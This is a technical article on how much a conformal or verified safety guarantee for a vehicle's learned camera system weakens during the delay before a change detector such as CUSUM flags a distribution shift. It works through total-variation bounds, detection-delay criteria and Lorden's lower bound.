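# How much a statistical safety guarantee weakens before a distribution shift is detected

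## What the guarantee promises, and what happens between a shift and its alarm

A statistical safety guarantee is an upper limit, calculated from data, on how often a system makes a particular kind of error. Engineers use such guarantees mostly for learned components, especially neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can check case by case. For example, a car's camera system might come with a guarantee that its estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead is wrong by more than two metres at most 5% of the time. The limit holds while the car encounters the kind of data used to calculate it. A distribution shift, which is a lasting change in the data, removes its basis. Engineers can add a monitor, a program that watches the data stream and raises an alarm when the data seem to have changed, but the monitor needs time to gather evidence. Between the shift and the alarm, the car relies on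 a guarantee that no longer holds. Results from sequential change detection (the statistics of spotting a change while data are still arriving), conformal prediction and bandit theory (the study of learning by repeated choice) bound the harm that can build up during this delay.

Suppose the engineers calibrated the camera system on dry roads, and rain begins halfway through a drive. Water blurs the images and the distance estimates get worse, but the system keeps reporting the same two-metre margin. Some steps later, the monitor reacts and a more cautious controller takes over.

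Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, took an existing object detector and chose its confidence threshold, the score above which a detection counts, so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on average. A threshold chosen on clear days missed 28 to 36% at night. A single threshold chosen for fog, rain, sand and snow together missed 25% in fog. Calibrating for the bad conditions brought the miss rate back under 20%, but at night it also produced between 43 and 117 spurious detections per image, which makes the night threshold impractical to use all day. Poor camera performance can also lead to collisions. *GSRAIN* (2026) reports closed-loop simulations in which the car collided at rainfall rates of 8.5 and 12.0 millimetres per hour, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in.

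### Where the 5% comes from

Conformal prediction is a common way to obtain such a limit. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes its simplest form, which uses a trained model and n examples with known answers that the model did not see in training. For a chosen rate α, the margin is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the model's absolute errors on those examples, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and α = 5%, that is the 950th smallest. The prediction region for a new case is the model's prediction plus or minus the margin. If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the joint ranking (ties aside), and only 50 of those places lie beyond the margin.

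The argument requires no knowledge of the model or the distribution, but it does require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. A violation occurs when the true value falls outside the region, and α is the nominal violation rate. The term "violation" also covers other events that a guarantee is meant to keep rare, such as a vehicle leaving the set of safe states.

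The strength of the guarantee depends on whether α applies to each step or to a whole run. A 5% limit per step allows an average of 500 violations in 10,000 steps. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) calibrates on whole runs instead. It summarises each calibration run's entire sequence of estimation errors as one number, and the resulting margin holds at all sampling times of a new run with probability at least 1 − α. This is a much stronger guarantee for the same α, but it requires the runs to be exchangeable, and wet runs are not exchangeable with dry ones, just as wet images are not exchangeable with dry images.

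Once it rains, errors are more often large enough to rank near the top, so the counting argument fails. The violation rate can then rise by an amount that depends on the distance between the old and new distributions, usually the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

The car may show no sign of this. The margin is a stored number from dry-road data, and checking it requires the true distance, which the car does not have. Taylor and colleagues write that a missed object "leaves no trace at run time". The detector's own confidence can even be misleading. In one simulated scene in *GSRAIN*, a detector mistook a nearby truck for a car, and its confidence in that answer increased as the rain got heavier. The problem can also persist. Barber and colleagues found that, on Australian electricity data,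 the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period.

The guarantee requires the calibration data, but not the training data, to match the deployment data. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applied a detector trained on one driving dataset to a second, using calibration examples from the second. The enlarged boxes contained the whole object about 70% of the time, above the 60% that the settings guaranteed.

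Formal proofs of safety have the same weakness. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues study neural-network controllers that engineers have verified under explicit assumptions about dynamics, perception and environment. The proof no longer applies when those assumptions fail, and redoing it during operation is hard because verification scales badly. This is a reason to monitor the assumptions themselves, so that a backup controller can take over in time.

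### Onset, alarm and delay

Time is divided into steps, for instance one per camera frame. The onset, ν, is the first step at which the data follow the new distribution. The alarm time, τ, is the step at which the monitor signals a change. The monitor can use only observations up to the current step, so whether τ equals 500 depends only on the first 500 observations. The fallback controller, which does not rely on the broken assumption, acts from the step after the alarm.

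| Steps | Data | In control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to ν − 1 | old distribution | normal controller, guarantee valid |
| ν to τ | new distribution | normal controller, guarantee void |
| τ + 1 onwards | new distribution | fallback |

The middle row shows the exposed steps, and their number, τ − ν + 1, is the detection delay. If rain sets in at step 6,000 and the alarm comes at step 6,009, the delay is ten steps. At ten steps a second, that is one second, during which the car travels 20 metres at 20 metres per second. An alarm before the onset is a false alarm, and its delay counts as zero.

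Many authors leave out the "+ 1". Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, define delay as τ − ν and note that Gary Lorden, who founded the worst-case theory of the subject, counted the extra step. A delay measure used for safety should include that step, because a violation can happen at the onset, before any alarm could have changed the controller.

The delay before an alarm can be measured from different starting points. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measures it from when the expected loss first exceeds its permitted level, which may be later than the first change in the data or may never happen. A change in something the model ignores, such as the colour of the road signs, does not affect its errors. Measuring from ν is simpler and includes every step on which the calibration no longer applies,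 but it treats the change as a single jump. Rain often builds up over minutes, in which case ν is somewhat idealised.

### Two ways to limit false alarms

A monitor could avoid any delay by raising an alarm at step 1 of every run, but it would be useless. False alarms are disruptive. Timans and colleagues give the example of a factory stopping its production line. Every statement about delay therefore comes with a limit on false alarms, and researchers use two kinds of limit.

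The mean time to false alarm, γ, is the expected time until the monitor alarms when no change ever occurs. Its reciprocal is the false alarm rate. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that theorists settled on it because the probability of an alarm before the onset is not well defined when the onset is a fixed but unknown step, with no probability distribution over its possible values. The mean time to false alarm avoids this problem because its definition doesn't involve an onset.

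The alternative is to cap the probability of any false alarm during a run of T steps. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, write this as P∞(τ ≤ T) ≤ δ, where the subscript ∞ means that no change happens.

A long mean time to false alarm does not guarantee that early false alarms are rare. A monitor that alarms at step 1 in half of all runs and at step 1,999,999 in the other half has a mean time to false alarm of one million steps. Well-behaved detectors are not this erratic. If false alarms arrive at a roughly constant rate, the chance of one within T steps is about T/γ, as long as T is much smaller than the mean time to false alarm, γ. The two criteria still differ over long runs. Huang and Veeravalli point out that the standard detectors with a constant threshold have a finite mean time to false alarm,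 so a false alarm becomes practically certain as the run grows. Capping the probability requires a threshold that rises with time or is tuned to the length of the run. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025), which studies a detector that adds up evidence and resets at zero, also uses the probability for finite runs and the mean time for unbounded ones.

Under either criterion, fewer false alarms mean a longer delay. A typical monitor accumulates evidence of a change and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Before any change, chance fluctuations occasionally push the total over the threshold. A higher threshold makes these false alarms rarer, but after a real change the total takes more steps to reach it.

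Reducing false alarms lengthens the detection delay moderately. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a Gaussian signal whose mean shifts from 0 to 1, with a 1% chance of the shift occurring at each step until it does. With a false-alarm probability of 12%, the average delay was about 7 steps. At 0.56% it was about 14, and at 0.00056% about 28. Between the last two settings, each tenfold cut in false alarms added between four and five steps, so the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the inverse of the false-alarm probability. No detector can avoid this growth, because the lower bound on delay that Huang and Veeravalli prove for long runs grows with the logarithm of 1/δ and with the logarithm of T.

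### Four measures of the damage

The ten exposed steps described earlier are part of a run of 10,000. Suppose the nominal violation rate is 5% and rain raises it to 40% (an invented figure). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that violations at different steps are independent and that the fallback brings the rate back to 5%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations from onset to alarm | 10 × 0.40 | 4 |
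| Expected excess violations | 10 × (0.40 − 0.05) | 3.5 |
| Probability of at least one violation from onset to alarm | 1 − 0.60¹⁰ | 99.4% |
| Expected violation rate over the whole run | (9,990 × 0.05 + 4) / 10,000 | 5.035% |

An auditor who saw only the last figure would find nothing wrong, because the rain added just 3.5 violations, and chance alone moves the number in such a run by about 22 in either direction (one standard deviation). But at least one violation during the delay was almost certain, compared with a 40% chance over ten dry steps.

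The right measure depends on what a violation does. The number of violations is a sensible measure of harm when each one is a bad distance estimate that the next frame corrects, and the excess is the part of that number due to the shift. But if a violation means that a car leaves its safe set, there may be no second violation to count, so the relevant measure is the probability of the first.

The expected number of violations and the probability of at least one don't determine each other. Suppose 99 runs in 100 pass without a violation during the delay, and the hundredth, where the monitor raises no alarm for a very long time, has 400. The expected number is again 4, but the probability of at least one is 1%. Clustering has a similar effect. If the camera misses a truck in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. If all ten exposed steps had the same outcome, the probability of at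 least one violation would drop from 99.4% to 40%, with the expected number still at 4. The probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number, which is a useful bound when the expected number is well below one but not when it is 4, since no probability exceeds 1.

The running average is also a poor guide for the monitor because it responds slowly to a shift. If the risk jumps to 40% after 6,000 steps at 5%, the average takes roughly 176 more steps to rise from 5% to 6%. Timans and colleagues therefore test the risk at each moment. They note that these momentary risks determine the running average, but not vice versa.

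### A running example

The later bounds all use the same example so that they can be compared. A run lasts 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of driving at ten steps a second. At each step the monitor receives a score, such as a measure of how unusual the camera image looks. The scores are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. Their mean is 0 before the onset of the shift and 1 from the onset on, and the monitor's designer knows both distributions. The threshold gives a mean time to false alarm of one million steps, or about 28 hours of driving. If false alarms occur at a roughly constant rate, a run without a shift has about a 1% chance of one.

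A shift of one standard deviation is fairly large, but a single score is weak evidence of it, because scores exceed 0.5 in 31% of steps before the onset and in 69% after it. Smaller shifts are far harder to detect. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a signal whose mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. The change is not visible in the plot, and their detector needed about 500 more steps to find it.

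In the example, the nominal violation rate of 5% applies until the shift begins. After that, the rate depends on how the rain affects the camera's errors, which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

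## How much a bounded shift raises the violation rate at each step

A limit on the size of the shift also limits the violation rate, even if nobody knows how rain affects the camera's errors. If P is the old distribution of one step's data, Q is the new one, and ε is the total variation distance between them, then by definition no event's probability differs by more than ε between P and Q. A violation is an event, so if its probability is at most α under P, it is at most α + ε under Q. With α = 5% and ε = 10%, the violation rate after the onset is at most 15%.

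The inequality still holds in conformal prediction, where the margin comes from random calibration data. Correia and Louizos (2025) give a short proof in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. For each possible error in the new case, some fraction of calibration sets would produce a margin that covers it. This fraction lies between 0 and 1, so its average differs by at most ε between P and Q.

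No tighter bound follows from ε alone, because Q could move probability ε from harmless outcomes to violations. Most shifts raise the violation rate by less than ε. In the running example, the scores' mean moves from 0 to 1, which gives ε = 38.3%. If a violation meant a score above 1.645, its probability would be 5% before the onset and 26% after it, well below the upper bound of 43.3%. A shift can even lower the violation rate. Barber and colleagues point out that coverage rises if the data become less noisy, and the distance doesn't show whether the violation rate rose or fell.

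The inequality gives a loose bound when violations are rare. If α is one in a million and ε is 1%, the bound is about 10,000 times the nominal rate. Limiting the ratio of new to old probabilities works better. If no outcome becomes more than three times as likely, the violation rate at most triples. Barber and colleagues prove a bound that multiplies α instead of adding to it, but it requires the stronger assumption that the data follow a Huber contamination model, in which a small fraction comes from another, arbitrary distribution.

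### Old calibration data, new case

Barber and colleagues also prove a more general theorem, which covers data that drift or depend on one another. Each calibration example i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the margin becomes a weighted quantile of the errors. Let R be the list of all n + 1 errors, including the new one, and let Rⁱ be the list after the new case and example i have swapped places. Then

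loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ · TV(R, Rⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where TV is total variation distance and both sums run over the n calibration examples. If the data are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee comes back.

Just after a change point, all n calibration examples come from the old distribution and only the new case comes from the shifted one. For independent data, the swap distance is at most 2ε − ε², about double ε, because swapping the new case with a calibration example puts both in the wrong place. With equal weights and ε = 10%, the general theorem limits the loss to almost 19 percentage points, while the simple inequality limits it to 10. The general theorem therefore gives the weaker guarantee in this situation, which is the one that matters before an alarm.

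The weights are meant to reduce the loss by favouring recent data. If each step into the past multiplies the weight by a factor ρ below 1, then k examples after the change, the loss is at most ρᵏ, however large the change was. A smaller ρ makes this bound shrink faster but leaves fewer examples with much weight. The weighted method also assigns about 1 − ρ of the total weight to an infinitely large error, and the margin becomes infinite when that share exceeds α. A 5% limit therefore needs ρ of at least 0.95. With ρ = 0.95, the bound on the loss is still 60% ten examples after the change, and it takes 59 examples to fall below 5%. The method also needs the true answer for each example, which the car doesn't have.

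Barber and colleagues simulated 2,000 observations in which the relation between input and output changed twice. Ordinary conformal prediction, refitted at every step to all past data, covered 83.5% of cases on average against a target of 90%, and its coverage dropped steeply after each change. Weights with ρ = 0.99 raised the average to 88.4%.

### Measuring the errors instead of the images

For camera images, the distance between the raw data distributions is nearly useless for bounding the rise in the violation rate. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with independent Gaussian noise, and every pixel becomes brighter by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. A person would hardly notice, but the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is above 99.999%, because the small differences across all the pixels together distinguish the two distributions almost perfectly.

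The guarantee concerns the error rather than the pixels, and it is violated when the error exceeds the margin. The relevant distance is therefore the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions of the error. This distance depends only on events of the form "the error is at most x", so it never exceeds the total variation distance. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) prove in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* that when the calibration errors all come from one continuous distribution and an independent new error comes from another, the loss of coverage is at most this distance, without the doubling.

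The two distances can differ greatly. For example, on dry roads the error in the camera's distance estimate is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 metre, so a margin of 1.96 metres gives a 5% violation rate. A change in the light then shifts average image brightness by five of its own standard deviations, but the detector compensates almost completely, and the mean error shifts by only 10 centimetres.

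| Distance between old and new | Value | Ceiling on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, brightness alone | 98.8% | none (above 100%) |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, size of the error | 0.24% | 5.24% |

The actual rate is 5.11%. A monitor that watched brightness would raise an alarm almost at once, although the guarantee had barely weakened.

Paul and Kuchibhotla construct a more extreme case, in which the calibration errors are fixed at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and the new error is uniform over the same range. The total variation distance between any one calibration error and the new one is 1, so Barber and colleagues' bound on the loss for independent data approaches 200%. For a somewhat wider prediction interval, Paul and Kuchibhotla limit the loss to 3/(2n), or 0.15% for n = 999 examples.

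Using such distances requires knowing the new error distribution, which normally takes labelled data from after the shift. Correia and Louizos try to do without labels. In a classification task, the model gives a score to every possible label, so the true label's score lies between the lowest and highest scores for each image. Collecting these lowest and highest scores over many images gives a lower and an upper distribution, with the true score distribution between them. Their bound uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another.

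The result limits the coverage loss averaged over every α from 0 to 1, so the loss at α = 5% could be much larger. The paper also derives a version for a single α, but describes it as loose and of limited practical use. That version includes a correction for sampling error, which adds about 16 percentage points at 90% confidence with 300 independent examples from each distribution. If only ten examples came from the new distribution, as after a ten-step delay, that distribution's part of the correction alone would be 43 points.

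Large shifts in the errors do occur. Correia and Louizos calibrated an image classifier for 90% coverage on clean pictures and tested it on ImageNet-C, a collection of pictures damaged by noise, blur, fog and other effects. Average coverage was 79% at the mildest of five severity levels, 59% at the middle one and 30% at the worst. Since coverage can't fall by more than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the clean and damaged scores, the 60-point loss at the worst level means that this distance was at least about 60%, averaged over the types of damage.

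### Small changes to everything

Total variation distance works well for a shift that changes a few cases completely. It is less useful for a shift such as rain, which changes nearly every image a little, because even a small displacement of every value can give the maximum distance of 1. Designers of safety filters, which override a controller when its plan looks dangerous, therefore often assume a limit on how far each value can move.

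Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, consider every distribution reachable by moving each disturbance by at most a fixed radius. Their safety function is positive when a simulated trajectory stays safe, and it changes by at most L per unit of disturbance. Each trajectory that fails under the new distribution therefore has a counterpart under the old one whose safety value is at most L times the radius. So the worst-case failure probability is no higher than the probability, under the old distribution, of a safety value at or below that threshold. Engineers can estimate this probability by simulating the old distribution alone.

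The Lévy–Prokhorov distance allows both kinds of change at once, so every case may move a little and a small share may move anywhere. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) derives the exact worst-case coverage when both changes are bounded. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this result to planning by raising the quantile level by the share that may move anywhere, then adding the maximum small displacement to the margin. For the camera, suppose every error may grow by up to 30 centimetres and 2% of frames may go wrong arbitrarily. If the margin stays at 1.96 metres, the violation rate is at most 11.7%, which is the dry-road probability of an error above 1.66 metres (9.7%) plus 2%. To keep the rate at or below 5%, the engineers would need a margin of 2.47 metres, which is the 97% quantile of dry-road errors (2.17 metres) plus 0.30 metres.

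### From one step to many

A bound for one step does not cover a whole stretch of driving, because the distances accumulate. A dry drive and a wet drive can be sampled jointly so that they agree as often as possible. If the two distributions for the next step are within ε of each other in total variation after every shared history, the drives can agree at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, and throughout H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. The total variation distance between the two H-step trajectories is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, which is at most Hε. If the steps are independent, the condition on histories holds automatically. The condition matters in a car because a bad estimate changes the steering, which changes the next image.

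The probability of any event over the H steps, such as at least one violation, rises by no more than this distance.

| ε per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 38.3% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At ten steps a second, a per-step distance of 1% makes the bound nearly useless within half a minute. Guarantees calibrated on whole runs weaken in the same way, unless the engineers can limit the shift in the single number that summarises each run's errors. Cherenson and colleagues note a related problem with repeated safety checks. Their certificate holds for each check separately, and a guarantee for a whole drive requires ever stricter limits on the individual checks.

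These figures are often too high. For a Gaussian signal whose mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, ε is 4.0% per step, and the table's formula gives 98% after 100 steps, while the exact distance is 38%. For such a signal, a small distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 steps multiply it by about ten, not 100.

Even the exact trajectory distance can't give a useful bound for the whole time until a likely alarm. An alarm within H steps of the onset is also an event in the trajectory, and its probability is tiny without a shift. If its probability is 90% with the shift, the trajectory distance must be about 90% or more, and the ceiling on the probability of a violation is at least that high. Useful limits on the damage before an alarm have to come from bounding the violations at each step.

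### Average rates and rates given the past

The 5% violation rate in a guarantee is an average, and guarantees differ in what they average over. Before the shift is detected, the useful quantity is the violation rate at the next step given everything seen so far. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) describe this as the ideal for data that arrive one step at a time in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*.

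| Guarantee | What the violation rate averages over |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | calibration sets and new cases |
| Calibration-conditional version | new cases, for all but a small share of calibration sets |
| Adaptive conformal inference | the steps of a long run |
| History-conditional guarantee | the next case only |

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sorts methods for shifted data by the difference between the first two rows. A car gets only one calibration set. With 999 examples and a 5% target, the true violation rate for that set is typically within 0.7 points of 5%, and with 95% probability it is below about 6.2%. If frames were independent, past frames would give no further information about the next one, so the 6.2% bound would also hold given the history. Adjacent video frames are far from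 independent, so a camera needs a separate argument for a bound that holds given the history.

Adaptive conformal inference, by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, widens the margin after every violation and narrows it slightly after every success. The long-run share of violations then approaches α for any data, even data chosen by an adversary, but this guarantees little about any given step. Liang and colleagues prove that a method can achieve the average exactly with prediction regions that are always either empty or infinite. At α = 5%, it could output a region that allows any distance on 19 steps and an empty region, which makes a violation certain, on the twentieth.

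The adaptive method also needs violations to adjust. If its step size is 5 centimetres, each violation widens the margin by 4.75 centimetres, so widening it by a metre takes at least 22 violations. Like the weighted method, it needs the true distance after each step.

The distinction between an average violation rate and one that holds given the past matters because the detection delay depends on the same data as the violations. Suppose that in half of all rainy drives the monitor reacts after 2 steps and the camera makes no errors before then. In the other half, the monitor reacts after 18 steps, and 80% of those steps are violations. Multiplying the average delay of 10 steps by the average rate across drives of 40% gives 4 violations, but the expected number is 7.2 because the long delays coincide with the high rate. A limit on the rate that holds given the past prevents this underestimate.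 If the nominal limit α holds after every history, and the old and new distributions of the next step are within ε of each other after every history, then the limit α + ε holds after every history under the new distribution.

Liang and colleagues' method comes closer to this ideal. It looks for drift in its own record of violations and recalibrates when it finds any. Over T steps with N changes, the sum of the expected deviations from the target rate, given the past, grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. They prove that no method relying only on past scores can do better. This bound describes growth over long runs, so it doesn't help much with a ten-step delay. With the constants in their theorem and α = 5%, the drift detector needs at least 885 steps to react, even if every prediction region misses.

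### Who could know ε?

Everything so far assumes a limit on the size of a future shift. Barber and colleagues write that their result is meaningless when the distances are large, and that users need some prior knowledge that they aren't. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical usefulness of such corrected guarantees "debatable". Cherenson and colleagues assume that the radius is known, and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter when it isn't. Tuning the radius may well make a vehicle safer, but it doesn't limit how far conditions such as the weather can shift.

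Physical knowledge can sometimes supply the limit. If a wiper blade blocks the lens in at most one frame in fifty and changes nothing else, the total variation distance for a randomly chosen frame is at most 2%, whatever the blocked frames look like. But a wiper moves regularly, so which frame it will block is predictable from earlier frames, and the distance for that frame, given the earlier ones, may be close to 1. Limits on displacement are often easier to defend. A sensor's maximum error or an actuator's maximum force can justify a radius of the kind Cherenson and colleagues use, although it doesn't justify a small total variation distance.

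The other source is trials in the conditions that engineers expect. Engineers can measure the violation rate directly in these trials, so they don't need ε for the conditions tested. The night-time miss rates from Taylor and colleagues are measurements of this kind. With 1,000 independent wet frames and a true rate of 26%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. The inequality also covers nearby conditions, because the violation rate in any weather within ε of a tested condition is at most the tested rate plus ε. With a broad set of trials, ε is the distance from the nearest tested condition instead of the distance from dry roads, and it may be much smaller.

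Trials can't cover weather that nobody thought of, and extrapolating from mild conditions is risky. On ImageNet-C, the violation rate was about 21% at the mildest severity and 70% at the worst.

For a large enough shift, the inequality no longer limits the violation rate. If the mean of a Gaussian score moves by two standard deviations, ε is 68%. At 3.9 standard deviations ε reaches 95%, so with α = 5%, α + ε reaches 100%. Unless the engineers measure the errors directly, they must then allow for a violation at every exposed step, and only a short detection delay can limit the number of violations.

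## How long an alarm takes on average, in the worst case

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard monitor that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. In the running example, it raises its alarm about 28 steps after the onset on average, or 2.8 seconds of driving. No monitor with as few false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

### Adding up the evidence

CUSUM turns each score into a log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of the score's probability density after the shift divided by its density before. A positive value is evidence of a shift. In the running example, where the mean moves from 0 to 1, the log-likelihood ratio is simply the score minus 0.5. CUSUM adds these values up and goes back to zero whenever the total becomes negative:

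W₀ = 0, Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ),

where ℓₙ is the log-likelihood ratio of the n-th score. The alarm time τ is the first step at which Wₙ reaches a threshold b. The following run uses invented scores, a threshold of 3 and a shift at step 5.

| Step | Score | Log-likelihood ratio | Total Wₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 (reset) |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
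| 5 (onset) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.7 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at step 9, so the delay is five steps. The last reset happened at step 3, so step 4 is the most likely onset. This estimate is one step too early.

Without resets, the monitor would detect rain too slowly to be useful after a long dry drive. The log-likelihood ratios average −0.5 before the onset, so a plain sum would be near −3,000 after 6,000 steps. In the rain, the sum would rise by about 0.5 a step and need another 6,000 steps to return to zero. With resets, Wₙ is the strongest evidence so far for any possible onset, and the monitor needs to store only one number.

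A threshold of b = log γ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ. Let Rₙ be the sum, over every possible onset k, of the product of the likelihood ratios from step k to step n. If no shift happens, each likelihood ratio averages 1, so Rₙ grows by 1 per step on average, and its average value at the alarm equals the mean time to false alarm. At the alarm, the largest product is at least eᵇ, and the sum can't be smaller than its largest term, so the mean time to false alarm is at least eᵇ = γ. Veeravalli and Banerjee argue similarly for the Shiryaev–Roberts detector, which compares Rₙ itself with a threshold.

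A threshold b of 13.8 guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least one million steps. This is cautious, since the actual mean is about 6.4 million steps and a threshold of 12.0 would be enough for one million. The running example keeps 13.8 because its guarantee needs no numerical approximation.

After the onset, the log-likelihood ratio averages D per step, where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old. For Gaussian scores with variance 1, D is half the square of the shift in the mean, so D is 0.5 here. At that rate, the total needs 27.6 steps to reach 13.8. The total usually overshoots the threshold slightly, which adds steps, and resets soon after the onset remove some, so the two effects nearly cancel. The mean delay is 28.0 steps, counting the onset itself. With a threshold of 12.0, it would be about 24.

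### Three definitions of average delay

The average delay is 28 steps if the rain begins when CUSUM's total is zero, and about three steps shorter if the total is 2. So the average delay depends on when the shift begins and on the scores before it. Theorists use three definitions of average delay, named after Albert Shiryaev, Moshe Pollak and Gary Lorden. Below, Eν means the average when the shift begins at step ν.

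| Criterion | Definition | What may determine the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev | E(τ − ν + 1, given τ ≥ ν), with ν random | chance, with known probabilities |
| Pollak | largest value, over all ν, of Eν(τ − ν + 1, given τ ≥ ν) | anything unrelated to the scores |
| Lorden | largest value, over all ν and all earlier scores, of Eν(max(τ − ν + 1, 0), given the first ν − 1 scores) | anything, including the earlier scores |

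For any monitor, Shiryaev's value is at most Pollak's, and Pollak's is at most Lorden's, as Moustakides (2008) shows in *Sequential change detection revisited*.

Shiryaev's criterion requires a probability distribution for the onset, and engineers rarely have one for the weather. Even a correct distribution may shorten the delay only slightly. If the onset has a known probability ρ at each step, the denominator in Veeravalli and Banerjee's formula for the delay is D + |log(1 − ρ)| instead of D. With ρ = 1% and D = 0.5, the denominator rises from 0.50 to 0.51, which shortens the delay by 2%.

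For CUSUM, Pollak's and Lorden's values are equal. The CUSUM total can't go below zero, so no history before the shift gives a longer average delay than starting from zero, and the total is always zero when the shift happens at step 1. In the running example, both values are 28 steps, while the average delay is about 27 steps for a shift at a late step whose timing is unrelated to the scores.

Other monitors can be far more sensitive to history. One example is an exponentially weighted moving average that keeps 90% of its old value at each step and adds 10% of the new score. If a run of low scores has pulled the average down to −0.5 when the shift begins, its expected path reaches any given alarm level about four steps later than it would from zero. Gaussian scores can pull the average arbitrarily low, so Lorden's value for this monitor is infinite. Pollak's value is finite because such histories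 are very rare. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) cites an earlier result that even a well-tuned moving average takes 23% longer than CUSUM to detect a shift in a Gaussian mean.

### When the car itself causes the shift

Experts disagree about which worst case to use. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, call Lorden's criterion overly pessimistic and consider Pollak's better suited to practice. Moustakides argued in 2008 that the two criteria describe different situations. Pollak's assumes that whatever causes the change acts independently of the data. Moustakides argued that Lorden's is appropriate if the observations carry even partial information about the events that can trigger the change.

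In a controlled vehicle, the timing of a shift usually depends on earlier scores. Suppose the controller speeds up after a run of low scores, because low scores suggest clear images, and the higher speed then blurs the images. The shift begins just after the scores that make the monitor slowest to detect it. An average over histories gives those scores little weight, even though they come before every shift in this car. A safety claim for such a system therefore needs Lorden's criterion. For CUSUM, this criterion gives the same worst-case delay as the one that averages over histories.

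When engineers test a monitor by starting simulated rain at step 6,000 in every run, the onset does not depend on the scores. Moustakides warns that such simulations favour monitors designed on the assumption that it doesn't. To test a car that can cause its own shifts, the engineers would have to start each shift in the situations that cause it.

Lorden's criterion covers only the history that the monitor observes. *Detecting Changes in Hidden Markov Models* (2019) distinguishes four cases: the mechanism behind the change has access to the observations, the system's hidden state, both or neither. A hidden state, such as the temperature of the lens, does not lengthen the worst-case delay if the scores after the onset are independent of it. If a cold lens both triggers the shift and makes the later scores less informative, the worst case must include the hidden state too. According to the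 paper, the rule behind the change is usually unknown, so nobody can compute the delay for it.

### Why no monitor is much faster

Lorden developed much of his early work on change detection with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) in *Beyond boundaries*. In 1971 he proved a limit for all monitors. If the mean time to false alarm is at least γ, the worst-case average delay is at least

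(log γ / D) × (1 + a term that vanishes as γ grows).

Veeravalli and Banerjee outline a later proof by Tze Leung Lai, which has two steps.

The first step is to find an onset at which the monitor is slow to raise an alarm. We divide the time without a shift into blocks of m steps. If the chance of an alarm in every block, given none before, were above m/γ, the first alarm would take fewer than γ/m blocks on average, and so fewer than γ steps. That would contradict the limit on false alarms, so in at least one block this chance is at most m/γ.

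In the second step, the shift begins at the start of that block. If the log-likelihood ratios in the block add up to at most V, the observed scores are at most eⱽ times as probable with the shift as without it. The chance of an alarm within the block is then at most eⱽ × m/γ, plus the chance that the sum exceeds V. The sum grows by about D per step. If m is somewhat less than log γ / D, one can choose V between the sum that m steps normally produce and log γ. Both terms then become very small as γ grows, so the alarm almost certainly comes after the block.

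CUSUM's delay is also log γ / D to a first approximation, so the limit cannot be raised at that level of approximation. In 1986, George Moustakides proved the stronger result that CUSUM minimizes Lorden's criterion for every γ above 1, provided the scores are independent with known distributions and the threshold gives a mean time to false alarm of exactly γ.

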